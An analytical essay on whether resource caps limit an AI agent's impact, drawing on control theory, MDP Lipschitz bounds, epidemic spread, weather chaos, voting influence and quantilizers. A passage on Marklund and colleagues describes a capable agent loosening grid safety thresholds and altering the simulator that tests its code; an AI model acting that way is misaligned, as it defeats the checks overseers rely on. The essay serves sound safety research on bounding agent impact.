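# Small expenditures with large effects, and whether resource limits can bound an agent's impact

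## The question and the ideas it needs

A resource cap is a fixed limit on something an agent uses up, such as money, computation, energy, time or number of actions. People set such caps on employees, on computer programs, and increasingly on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, buying things or sending messages. An agent with a ten-dollar cap cannot spend eleven dollars. Whether the cap also limits the effects of the agent's actions is a separate question.

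Suppose two agents each have a budget of ten dollars. One spends all of it on paper, which is moved to a different building. The other spends one cent on a message claiming that a local bank has run out of cash and leaves the remaining $9.99 unspent. By the afternoon, depositors are queuing down the street to withdraw their savings.

### Resources, impact and leverage points

For the purpose of caps, a resource is something that use depletes. A password, a job title or a place on a mailing list is not a resource in this sense, because an agent can use it repeatedly and still have it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identity and liability for AI agents, uses the word more widely and counts permissions and rights as resources too, since an agent needs them to get past the barriers between it and its goal. That usage is sensible for lawyers, but a limit on permissions rules out particular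 actions, while a cap limits the total resources an agent can use across all its actions. An agent can therefore be tightly restricted by one and not at all by the other.

An agent's impact is the change in things people care about that would not have happened without its action. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of attempts to design AI systems with small side effects, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that any measure of impact needs a default world for comparison, a way to decide which differences count, and a model that predicts what the action will do.

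The natural default for comparison is the world in which the agent does nothing, though this gives awkward results in some cases. If the agent is driving a car into a bend, doing nothing means a crash, so ordinary steering counts as a large impact. Comparing with the world as it stood at the start would be worse, since everything other people did in the meantime would count as the agent's impact.

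Every act rearranges atoms, so a definition of impact has to specify which differences count. A purely physical measure gives absurd results. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which a machine works out that its actions have tipped the Earth slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. The definition therefore has to refer to what people care about, and this introduces a value judgment.

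Prediction matters because the world is chaotic. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger disturbs the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born and history takes another course. If effects like this counted, buying paper would have an enormous impact, and no cap would work because no action would be small. So only effects that someone could at least partly foresee should count. *low impact*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, raises the worry that this restriction might excuse a person who releases poison without knowing who will get hurt. It probably need not, because the poisoner can foresee that there will be victims without knowing who they are, just as the sender of the bank message can foresee a queue without knowing who will stand in it.

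A leverage point is a place where a small input produces a disproportionately large change. Systems analysts use the term similarly. Meadows's *Leverage Points* describes places in a company, an economy, a living body or an ecosystem where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything." Depositors' confidence in a bank is an example. A bank holds only part of its deposits as cash, so it can cover ordinary withdrawals but cannot pay all its depositors at once.

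### The claim under test

Write c(p) for what a plan p costs the agent in the capped resource, and I(p) for the plan's impact. The claim is that for a cap B there is a small, finite ceiling f(B) such that

I(p) ≤ f(B) for every plan p with c(p) ≤ B,

whatever the agent's goal.

The claim has to say "every plan" because of its last clause. An agent whose goal nobody knows might choose any plan within the resource cap, so the limit on impact has to hold for all of them, including the worst. If the claim held, it would be very useful, because whoever set the cap would not need to know the agent's goal or whether the agent was honest.

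To be useful, the ceiling f(B) on the loss an agent can cause with budget B has to be small, meaning a loss that the person setting the cap would accept. It should also fall as B falls, so that a tighter budget gives more safety. A ceiling that is merely finite is almost trivial to establish, because there is only so much on Earth to lose.

A single plan can break this. If the one-cent message does damage L, then f(B) is at least L for every cap B of one cent or more. Cutting the agent's budget from ten dollars to five, or even to fifty cents, still leaves it able to send the message. Only a cap below one cent rules out the message, and an agent on that budget cannot buy the paper either.

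Weaker versions of the claim replace "every plan" with "nearly every plan" or "every plan the agent can find". They are easier to defend but protect against less, and much of the disagreement about caps comes from people having different versions in mind.

### Why people hope for it

An outsider can easily count what an agent spends without understanding the agent, but its impact is hard to measure even afterwards. Software engineers already build this counting into agents. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for AI agents, includes a budget manager that checks the remaining allowance before each call to a language model and rejects calls above the limit. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers meter usage. The budget manager is meant to prevent runaway bills when an agent loops or keeps retrying, which doesn't require predicting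 the effects of the agent's actions.

*How to Count AIs* argues that AI agents face a "hard resource constraint" because they need computing power to run. More of it allows larger swarms and longer reasoning, and cutting it off ends the agent. Whoever controls an agent's resources therefore has leverage over its actions, even if the agent fears nothing and wants nothing in any deep sense. This seems right as an argument about incentives, but it does not cap an agent's impact. An agent that needs computing power next month has a reason to behave this month, yet it can carry out a single act that takes little computing power with what it already has.

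The most developed version of the hope that resource limits can bound an agent's impact comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people should think of advanced AI as a growing collection of specialized services, and that nobody needs one all-purpose agent with ambitions of its own. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he said that AI systems do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources."

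He proposed an economic mechanism. Services compete on speed and cost, so developers remove whatever uses resources without helping with the job. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, a translation system built for efficiency will not plan routes for vehicles. Planning takes a lot of computation, so a system trimmed in this way may lack the spare capacity to devise a perverse scheme. On this view, strong optimization makes a system narrower, although many writers treat it as the source of the danger.

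Drexler made this argument on the condition that the objective penalizes both resource consumption and off-task effects, meaning consequences outside the job. A resource cap limits consumption but does not penalize off-task effects. Drexler wrote that a service might perform unknown tasks, but not ones that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives." That leaves room for irrelevant tasks that use few resources, such as the bank message, which costs a cent. Pressure to economize will not remove the message, and it favours a harmful shortcut whenever the shortcut uses fewer resources than the proper method. Drexler acknowledged that the services model does not guarantee benign behaviour.

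Other writers propose limiting the agent's goal instead of its budget. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article on a wiki that covers AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, since more effort always yields more paperclips. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, tasks are useful because an AI with orders of limited scope can ask its user questions along the way, and its builders need not make it as powerful as possible. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky described the approach as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and trying to make sure it returns the right answer. He also listed obstacles. Extra power helps with nearly any goal, so designers would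 have to suppress the pull towards it throughout the system. Abilities also tend to come from a general architecture, so there is no separate module to turn down.

### The broomstick

The Arbital article on tasks contains an early warning about this. It uses the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick keeps going until the workshop floods. Suppose the order looks bounded in every way. It concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline of 1 pm, and the broomstick's score reaches its maximum of 1 once the cauldron is at least 90 percent full.

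If the broomstick maximizes its expected score, the bounds fail to limit its effort, even though its goal has a modest maximum. It can never be entirely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Even when its probability of success is very close to 1, another bucket would raise it slightly, and so would the bucket after that.

Arbital's fix is to change the decision rule so that the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can then find a good enough plan, carry it out and stop, which seems to qualify as a task. But the rule also permits flooding the workshop, since that fills the cauldron, and it permits a plan that fills the cauldron on time and destroys the world after 1 pm. It does not require a modest plan, or, in Arbital's terms, yet forbid excess efforts or excess impacts.

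A resource cap limits only one of these kinds of excess. If the broomstick is allowed only twenty buckets of water, it can't flood the workshop by carrying them. But if there is a dam above the workshop with a loose sluice gate, the broomstick can still cause a flood with one push, which uses none of the twenty buckets. Limiting this second kind of excess seems to require some penalty on the consequences themselves, such as an impact penalty.

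### How a small act becomes a large one

If an agent's budget did not supply the energy, money or effort behind a large effect, another source must have supplied it. This happens in four main ways.

1. The act releases energy or money that was already stored. A dropped match burns down a dry forest.
2. It recruits other people's effort. A false bomb warning empties a stadium.
3. It starts something that copies itself. A worm released from one computer spreads to a hundred thousand others.
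4. It is made at a position on which much depends. A clerk deletes the only copy of the key to a company's encrypted records.

Real cases mix them. The bank message recruits the depositors, and what the depositors move is money already stored in the bank.

In each case the cap fails for a slightly different reason. A cap on energy limits the work the agent does itself but not the forest's supply of fuel. A cap on the agent's own resources doesn't count other people's labour, and cutting the agent off from machinery does not remove this route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, observes that people and other software can turn a system's outputs into actions even when the system has no direct access to anything. With copying, the agent uses its own resources only for the first copy. If every copy makes two more, the twentieth round alone produces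 more than a million without using any more of the agent's resources. The *low impact* entry gives a fanciful example in which a machine told to paint all cars pink uses self-replicating paint, which keeps replicating after the last car is done. At a critical position, someone else already spent the resources, perhaps years earlier, to build the thing that depends on it.

Caps on time have a further weakness. They limit when the agent acts, and the effects can carry on after it has stopped.

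### What there is to find out

If the strict claim fails, caps might still be worth having, and how much they are worth depends on four questions of fact.

Are there actions in the setting at hand that use few resources but have very large effects? One example is enough to refute the strict claim for that setting, but the answer can differ between settings. A person walking in a dry forest can start a wildfire by dropping a match, while a robot sorting parcels inside a fenced warehouse might have no such action available.

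The risk depends on how common such actions are. If one in ten of the actions within an agent's resource limits is disastrous, an agent that means no harm will soon take one by accident. If the figure is one in a trillion, only an agent that is looking for such an action will find it, and there is little risk from careless agents or from rules that choose partly at random, such as quantilizers. Platonic Realms' *Portrait of James Clerk Maxwell* reproduces a passage in which the physicist guesses that everything above a certain rank has "singular points", where influences too small for a finite being to take account of may have results of the greatest importance, and that things of higher rank have more of these points. If he was right, societies and economies should have many of them.

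A message with large effects can cost a cent to send, but working out which message, to whom and on which day may take a great deal of work. That search uses computation and time, which people can cap. A cap could therefore limit impact indirectly, by leaving an agent without enough computation or time to discover powerful actions, even where carrying them out takes almost no resources. This looks like the best remaining argument for caps, but it is weak wherever somebody else has already done the search and published the answer.

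One question is whether anyone can stop or undo the effect. *Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025) asks for limits on an AI system's effects and the ability to interrupt them. Relying on interruption assumes that bad effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable. Resource caps do little to ensure this, because they usually act late. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that the traditional method is to kill a process when it exceeds its limit, and by then an agent may already have done something irreversible. If the damage costs only a cent, the agent never reaches the limit. For this reason, some engineers have begun to budget for risk separately. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on software development with AI agents, gives each task one budget for money and computation and another for risk, which covers reversibility and how far a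 failure would spread.

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Theorems can establish when actions that use few resources but have large effects must or cannot exist, and how much effort finding them must take, but only for systems that meet the theorem's assumptions. Researchers can simulate cascades, in which each failure causes further ones, and try every component of a model network to count how many set off a large cascade, but the count describes only the model. Records of blackouts and market crashes show that small triggers exist in real systems and how often large events occur, and official inquiries add how long people took to regain control. These sources seldom cover small faults that came to nothing, so they are a poor guide to how common triggers are. Measurements of computer worms and epidemics are most informative about stopping, because the speed of spread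 determines how much time people have to respond. Historical comparisons mainly help show that such actions exist, since historians choose cases that mattered, and case reports of leaked secrets have the same bias. A randomized trial can address search effort directly by comparing what people manage with and without a given source of help. Legal limits on quantities reflect where officials believed that amount tracks harm, which is more a judgment about how common exceptions are than a measurement of them. Tests and incidents with AI agents can show what present systems find, what resources they use to find it, and whether their operators noticed in time. Before-and-after studies of repairs to weak points can help show whether people can make such actions rarer or their effects easier to contain.

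## Mathematical conditions under which limited input means limited effect

The strict claim, that a cap B on spending puts a small ceiling f(B) on impact, fails in a world simple enough to describe in two lines:

1. The world is either intact or ruined, and pressing a button ruins it at no cost.
2. The press fits under every cap B, even B = 0, so f(B) is at least the value of the whole world.

A cap on the number of actions would exclude the button only if the cap were zero. The counterexample proves that a guarantee needs a second premise, about the world the agent acts on, that rules out such buttons. It doesn't prove that our world contains one. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines steady, offers several candidates for this premise.

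### Gain and feedback

Lecture slides on nonlinear control from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, define a system's gain as the largest amplification from input to output. A system with a gain of 5 produces output at most five times the size of its input. Engineers also use a weaker notion, bounded-input bounded-output stability. *A Condition for the L8-Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964) defines a version in which every bounded input must produce a bounded output, whatever state the system starts in.

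The button meets the weaker condition, because no press can destroy more than the whole world. It does not have finite gain, because the loss is large and the input is zero. Finite gain is the property that matters for resource caps, because it makes the limit on the effect shrink along with the budget.

Small inputs often grow through feedback. Put a microphone in front of the loudspeaker it feeds, and each sound goes round the loop again and again. If every trip multiplies it by K, a sound of size 1 adds up to

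1 + K + K² + K³ + …

For K below 1 this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − K), which is 10 at K = 0.9 and 100 at K = 0.99. At K = 1 every trip adds another full unit, and the total grows for as long as the loop runs. At K = 1.1 the sound is about 13,800 times its original size after 100 trips, and the 100 rounds before that add up to about 137,800 units.

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, proved a general version, now known as the small-gain theorem. If the total gain around the loop is below one, the loop stays bounded. The theorem does not require the components to respond in proportion to their inputs or to behave the same way over time. Someone who knows only the gains can therefore apply it.

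*Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021) states the theorem that two components feeding each other have a finite joint gain if each has a finite gain and the product of the two gains is below one. A loop can therefore contain a strong amplifier and still have a finite gain. For example, an amplifier with a gain of 3 meets the condition in a room that returns at most 0.3 of the sound, since 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

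A loop gain below one is sufficient to keep the effects of small inputs bounded, but it is not always necessary. When the gain is above one, the returning signal may still oppose the disturbance, as a thermostat's does. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* shows that, with a modified measure of gain, the condition is also necessary for certain systems, including some in which engineers must allow for perturbations that vary over time. Having to allow for such perturbations is closer to the position of someone who caps an agent's resources without knowing how the rest of the world will react.

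### Systems that are calm until someone pushes them

A linear system, in which doubling the input doubles the response, is easy to judge. If it settles down when left alone, it also responds in a bounded way to every bounded input. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag built much of his work on the fact that other systems offer no such assurance. Sontag (2002), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, his Bode Prize lecture to the IEEE Control Systems Society, uses this equation for a state x and an input u:

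dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u

With no input, x decays to zero. With u held at 1, x goes to infinity, taking about 2.4 units of time if it starts from zero. From the same start, the threshold for a constant input is u = 0.5. An input of 0.49 makes x settle at about 0.82, while 0.51 sends it to infinity. Tests from zero with inputs up to 0.49 would therefore not reveal that slightly larger inputs make x diverge.

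A spending cap limits the total input more directly than its strength, so suppose the agent delivers a total input B in one quick burst, before the decay can act. From rest, x then peaks at about tan(B), which is 1.6 for B = 1 and 14 for B = 1.5. As B approaches π/2, about 1.57, the peak grows without limit, so a budget of 1.6 does not limit x. If x already stands at 10, a burst of 0.1 is enough to make it grow without limit. A cap that is safe when the system is calm can therefore be useless when the same system is near failure, and the person who sets the cap may not know which situation the agent is in.

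Sontag's remedy is a stricter requirement called input-to-state stability. The influence of the system's starting state must fade, and the system must eventually settle within a distance of its equilibrium that depends only on the largest input it receives. If every system in a chain meets this requirement, the whole chain does too, so engineers can check the systems one at a time. But the gains multiply, so a chain of five systems that each amplify their input tenfold may amplify it 100,000-fold.

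Integral input-to-state stability bounds a system's motion by a running total of its input, which makes it the closest mathematical analogue of a spending cap. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* illustrates it with a robot arm whose hand slides in and out while the arm rotates. Moving the arm's target position back and forth within fixed limits can set off a resonance that drives the motion beyond any bound, yet the arm still satisfies the integral condition.

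The running total adds up a function of the input rate, and that function can grow faster than the rate itself. If it squares the rate, one unit delivered evenly over a second counts as 1, and the same unit delivered over a thousandth of a second counts as 1,000. A cap on total input would then need a cap on the delivery rate as well.

### Decision processes

Researchers usually model an agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The counterpart of gain here is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a difference in outputs to the difference in inputs that produced it. If the constant is K, two situations one unit apart will be at most K units apart after the next step.

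Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this to study how errors pile up when an agent plans with an imperfect model. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by how far one would have to move the probability, on average, to turn one set into the other. If the model is off by at most Δ at each step, its prediction after n steps is off by at most

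Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

The sum from the loudspeaker example applies here too. The algebra is the same whether a model makes a small error at every step or an agent changes the world slightly at every step. When K is below 1, the agent's changes never move the world further than Δ/(1 − K) from where it would otherwise have been.

Asadi and colleagues showed that the bound is exact for simple linear worlds, but it can be very loose elsewhere. In one of their examples, a robot moves on a grid with obstacles, and K is 2 because an obstacle can stop a robot on one square while a robot on the next square keeps moving. Over ten steps, the bound on the gap is 1,023 squares, even on a grid ten squares wide. A large K therefore shows only that this particular proof gives no useful bound.

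People care more about the rewards that follow from a state than about the state itself. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the matching bound for rewards. The bound divides by 1 − γK, where γ is the discount factor (the weight given to a reward one step later) and K now includes how the agent's own choices respond to the state. It holds only if γK is below one. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses a condition of the same form for worlds whose rules drift over time.

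Discounting makes the condition easier to meet. With K = 1.05 and γ = 0.9, the product is 0.945, which is below 1, so the ceiling is finite even though disturbances grow at every step. But the ceiling exists only because the formula discounts later effects. It gives a disaster fifty steps away about half a percent of its full weight, so relying on the ceiling means accepting that late harm counts for very little.

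A fixed number of steps also guarantees a finite bound. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) derives one in which the sum stops at the last step. This bound is finite for any K, but with K = 2 and fifty steps it exceeds a thousand trillion. Effects can continue after the agent stops, so the steps have to be counted until the effects end.

All these results assume that similar states offer similar actions. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that if the available actions change abruptly between two nearby states, smooth transitions no longer guarantee that they have similar values. For example, an agent missing one digit of a password is in nearly the same state as an agent with the whole password, but it can't log in.

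### Spread

For things that copy themselves, the reproduction number R corresponds to K. If each affected unit affects R others on average, one introduction produces an expected total of 1 + R + R² + … cases, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. An agent limited to B introductions therefore causes at most B/(1 − R) cases in expectation. Halving B halves this maximum, which is the kind of limit that resource caps rely on.

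Keeping R, the average number of further cases each case causes, below 1 limits the average size of an outbreak, but individual outbreaks can be much larger. Suppose the number of further cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. At R = 0.9 the average outbreak has 10 cases, but the standard deviation is 30, so an outbreak can by chance reach hundreds of cases.

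At R = 1 the expected total is infinite, and above 1 only the size of the population limits it. With R = 1.1 and the same Poisson assumption, about 82 percent of single introductions still die out. A cap of one attempt therefore leaves an 18 percent chance of a large outbreak, and a cap of ten leaves about 86 percent. In this case the budget changes the odds of an outbreak but has almost no influence on its size. Whether real worms and diseases have R above 1 has to be measured.

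### What a cap needs beside it

These results combine into one guarantee. Suppose that each unit spent moves the state of the world by at most s, that any displacement shrinks to at most K times its size at each step, with K below 1, and that a displacement of one unit costs people at most L per step. Then a cap B gives

impact ≤ L × s × B / (1 − K).

With L and s equal to 1 and K = 0.9, an agent with a budget of 10 can do at most 100 units of harm, and one with a budget of 5 at most 50. A resource cap together with a sensitivity bound on the environment therefore limits impact, whatever the agent wants. The guarantee fails for the button because no finite s describes it.

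Engineers can sometimes design a system so that limited input has only a limited effect. Sontag's Bode Prize lecture includes a theorem that whenever a controller can stabilize a system, one can redesign it so that the system also tolerates disturbances of any bounded size. In his example, the original controller leaves a system that behaves like the equation above, so a steady disturbance of 1 sends its state to infinity. With one corrective term added to the controller, the state settles at about 0.57 under the same disturbance. But the designer has to know the equations and control the machine, which might be possible in a fenced warehouse but not in a city, because nobody has the equations for one.

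### Weather, where shrinking the input may not shrink the effect

The atmosphere, the best-studied open system with known equations, may drastically violate the sensitivity bound. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz divided fluid systems into two categories (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019, *Atmospheric predictability*). In some systems, forecasters can make the error at any future date as small as they like by measuring the present more precisely, while in others they cannot reduce it below a certain size unless the initial error is exactly zero.

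Ordinary chaos is the milder case, because a small enough disturbance still has only a small effect by any given date. If errors double every three days, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and another tenfold improvement adds ten more. Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 behaves this way.

Lorenz's 1969 paper, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in fluids where large and small swirls interact, two almost identical states become as different as two states picked at random, within a time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error." Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the mechanism with a forecast that works for 7 days. Halving the grid spacing of the weather model lets it represent smaller swirls, but errors in those grow twice as fast,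 so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75. However many times the spacing is halved, the forecast cannot extend beyond 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

If Lorenz was right, no finite K exists for the atmosphere beyond about two weeks. A push a thousand times smaller would change the later weather just as much, so reducing an agent's budget could not lower the limit on how much it might change the weather.

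Researchers still dispute how firmly this holds. Mathematicians have proved that two-dimensional fluids have a finite Lipschitz constant over any period, which seems to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconciled the two results with theory and simulations. They found that if enough of the flow's energy is in small swirls, as in Lorenz's picture of the atmosphere, the constant breaks down as a model resolves finer detail. The exception is a model that resolves the scales at which viscosity smooths out the flow. Even then, the constant can be extremely large when viscosity is small, because the proof puts viscosity in the denominator of an exponent.

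Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, called it an open question whether the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, have Lorenz's barrier. They took evidence from simulations and operational forecasts to suggest that the effect exists for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the viscous scales. They also found it intermittent, and forecasters can often tell in advance when it will appear by running many slightly different forecasts. In a letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that molecular friction wipes out the flap of a real butterfly before it can cause a tornado. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that, in a two-dimensional model, interactions among many scales can make the large-scale flow more predictable.

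OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct, though very hard to learn from. According to The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the fluid starts at rest under a smooth force, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. So in these equations a limit on energy does not limit speed. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, and the proof does not settle whether Lorenz's barrier exists, because the breakdown of one flow is different from the divergence of two nearly identical flows.

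### Which differences matter, and who can aim them

Even if the atmosphere has no finite K, a wave of the hand need not have a large impact, because most of the change is in detail that nobody values. The wave may alter which days next month are rainy and leave the climate as it was. A small perturbation can change the state of a chaotic system, but Imperial College London's *Computation and the real world* describes it as unclear whether it can also change the statistics. In terms of the guarantee above, L can be small for averages even when K is large for details.

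Whether a tornado hits a house or an empty field matters a great deal to the family who lives there. But if nobody can work out which push sends the tornado where, a push is as likely to save the house as to destroy it, and its expected harm is about zero. The sensitivity to small pushes that makes the effect so large also prevents anyone from aiming it. Since only effects that someone could at least partly foresee count as impact, such a push has almost none. Critics of impact penalties also raise chaos as an objection, because a penalty needs a way to exclude these effects.

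Unlike the butterfly, the sender of the bank message can aim for a particular effect, because they know roughly what will happen. The same is true of anyone who presses a labelled button. A dangerous leverage point has high gain and a predictable direction. Chaotic systems can briefly have such points. Palmer describes states of Lorenz's 1963 model that lie almost midway between its two regimes, where a slight difference decides which regime comes next. An agent that could measure such a state accurately enough, shortly before the switch, could choose the outcome with very little force. The predictability horizon limits how early it can do this.

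### Voting rules

For collective decisions, a theorem limits how far careful design can remove high-gain points. It applies to any rule that turns the yes-or-no votes of n participants into a yes-or-no result and is balanced, meaning that each result is equally likely if every vote is a fair coin flip. A participant's influence is the probability that their vote decides the result when everyone else's vote is a coin flip. In *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that under every such rule at least one participant has an influence of at least a constant times log n / n.

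An elementary argument gives a bound of 1/n, and the theorem improves it by a factor of log n. This is the best possible bound up to a constant factor, as shown by a known rule that divides the participants into small tribes and returns yes if any tribe votes yes unanimously.

Majority voting gives every voter far more influence than this minimum. A vote decides the result only when all the others tie, which has a probability of about √(2/(πn)). With a million and one voters, that is about 1 in 1,250, while log n / n is about 1 in 72,000. A dictatorship is the other extreme, where one vote has an influence of 1 and the others have none.

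The theorem means that a group of n people making a joint decision cannot reduce everyone's influence to zero, or even to an equal 1/n share. Casting a vote takes almost no resources, but a vote that changes the result has an effect as large as the difference between the two outcomes. Kahn, Kalai and Linial also showed that some coalition can almost always decide the result, even though its share of the participants shrinks towards zero as n grows. An agent that can win over a few well-chosen people may therefore have a larger effect than its budget suggests.

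The guaranteed influence is small, however, and treating votes as fair coin flips is a strong assumption. If each of a million voters leans 51 to 49 towards yes, the chance of a tie falls below one in 10⁸⁰, so a single ballot almost never matters. But an agent that knows how the others will vote can choose to act only on the rare close decisions, so average influence can understate what a well-informed agent can do.

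### Who could check the premises

The bound is only as certain as the values of the constants s, K and L. Each is a worst case over every state the agent could reach and every action it could take there. Tests can show that a constant is at least as large as the largest observed ratio, but they cannot rule out a larger value, because an untested combination of state and action may be a button or may lie just past the line at 0.5 in Sontag's equation. The agent can also change the constants. If it spends its budget on building a button, the bound has to cover the world with the button in it.

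Simulators do not get around this, because they can be less sensitive to small changes than the systems they model. Palmer reports an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial error in weather forecasts a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models the error still grew fast, as expected from Lorenz's argument. An AI forecasting model trained on past weather data did not reproduce that growth at all, so an auditor who used it to estimate the atmosphere's sensitivity would have underestimated that sensitivity. Asadi and colleagues found benefits in limiting the Lipschitz constant of learned models, which makes sense for planning but does not make the real system less sensitive.

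L may be the hardest of the constants to check. Schimpf and Fluri point out in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the world has practically infinitely many states, and that people can assign well-calibrated values to only a small subset of them. But L bounds harm per unit of displacement, so it has to hold for every state the agent might bring about, including those nobody has thought to value. Schimpf and Fluri also want the guarantees of any method for limiting side effects, and the settings in which they hold, to be stated before the agent first acts in the real world. By that standard, anyone who offers a cap as a safeguard would have to publish s, K and L with it and specify the part of the world they apply to.

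## What it costs to find a powerful action: theorems and arguments

The button that ruins the world without using any resources is a strong counterexample partly because the agent can see which button it is. If it were unlabeled among a billion identical buttons that do nothing, pressing it would still use no resources, but an agent allowed ten presses would have about one chance in a hundred million of ruining the world. To do it on purpose, the agent would need about 30 bits of information to identify the button, because 30 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2³⁰ cases, slightly more than a billion.

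This is the strongest reply to the counterexample, because people can cap the information and computation a search uses, even when the act it finds uses no resources.

An agent can run short of either information or computation while having enough of the other. For example, an agent with an encrypted list of the button labels may have all the information it needs but not enough computation to decrypt the list.

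### Information as the price of control

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved a limit of this kind for any device that steers a system. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the system's state. Control lowers entropy by bringing a system that could have been in many states into one of a few.

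A blind controller does the same thing whatever the state, like a timer that turns on the heating at six. A feedback controller measures first, like a thermostat. The theorem compares them:

ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

Here ΔH is the entropy that each controller removes, taking the best blind controller, and I is the information the feedback controller gathers, in bits. Each bit gathered therefore lets the feedback controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best blind controller can.

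Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping leaves both positions equally likely. With one look it can always leave the switch down, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor errs one time in ten, it gathers only about 0.53 bits and leaves the switch up one time in ten. Setting twenty independent switches takes twenty bits. According to *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008), only new information counts when a controller measures repeatedly, so checking one switch twice does not help with the others. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to other convex cost functions.

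The theorem's ceiling includes whatever a blind action can do, so it does not fully supply what a resource cap lacks, a ceiling that falls as the budget falls. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a throttle and a hand brake as examples of blind control, because they work the same way whatever the car is doing. A master switch that turns all twenty switches off removes twenty bits of entropy and needs no information. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) contains a short proof of the same point, in which an agent overwrites a target with a fixed value and learns nothing about a hidden state of the system, much as someone can wipe a disk without reading it.

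The theorem also limits only reductions in entropy, while much harm increases it. There are many more ways for a vase to be in pieces than to be whole, so smashing one needs no information about it. The limit therefore applies to harm that needs accuracy, such as opening a combination lock or steering a vehicle to one address, but not to harm that consists of breaking things.

### Selecting from a trusted baseline

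Limits on search are more promising against accidents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that maximizes an imperfect version of what its designer wants. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe happens because the agent is competent. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. A coding agent that makes random changes to an electricity grid's software would struggle to get any of them accepted. A very capable agent whose score depends on reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

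Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little the designer conveys about their real preferences, there is some objective and some positive level of optimization at which the agent does better than an uninformed one. They suggested keeping the agent close to a base policy or stopping its learning early, and interpreted both as limits on the information it acquires about its environment. The theorem does not specify the safe level. The model also assumes that random behaviour is harmless, which is more plausible for a robot that falls over than for a person striking matches in a dry forest.

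Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) turns this idea into a decision rule with a numerical guarantee. A quantilizer starts with a trusted baseline, such as the actions a human employee might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random from that fraction according to the baseline probabilities.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property behind the guarantee. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 discards the lowest-scoring 99 percent of the baseline distribution and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 100 so that they sum to one. No action can therefore become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the baseline. If an employee would cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten million. If the disaster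 costs a trillion dollars, the expected loss per decision is $1,000 for the employee and at most $100,000 for the quantilizer. The increase is that large only when the disastrous action has a high score, and if the action falls in the lower 99 percent, its probability drops to zero.

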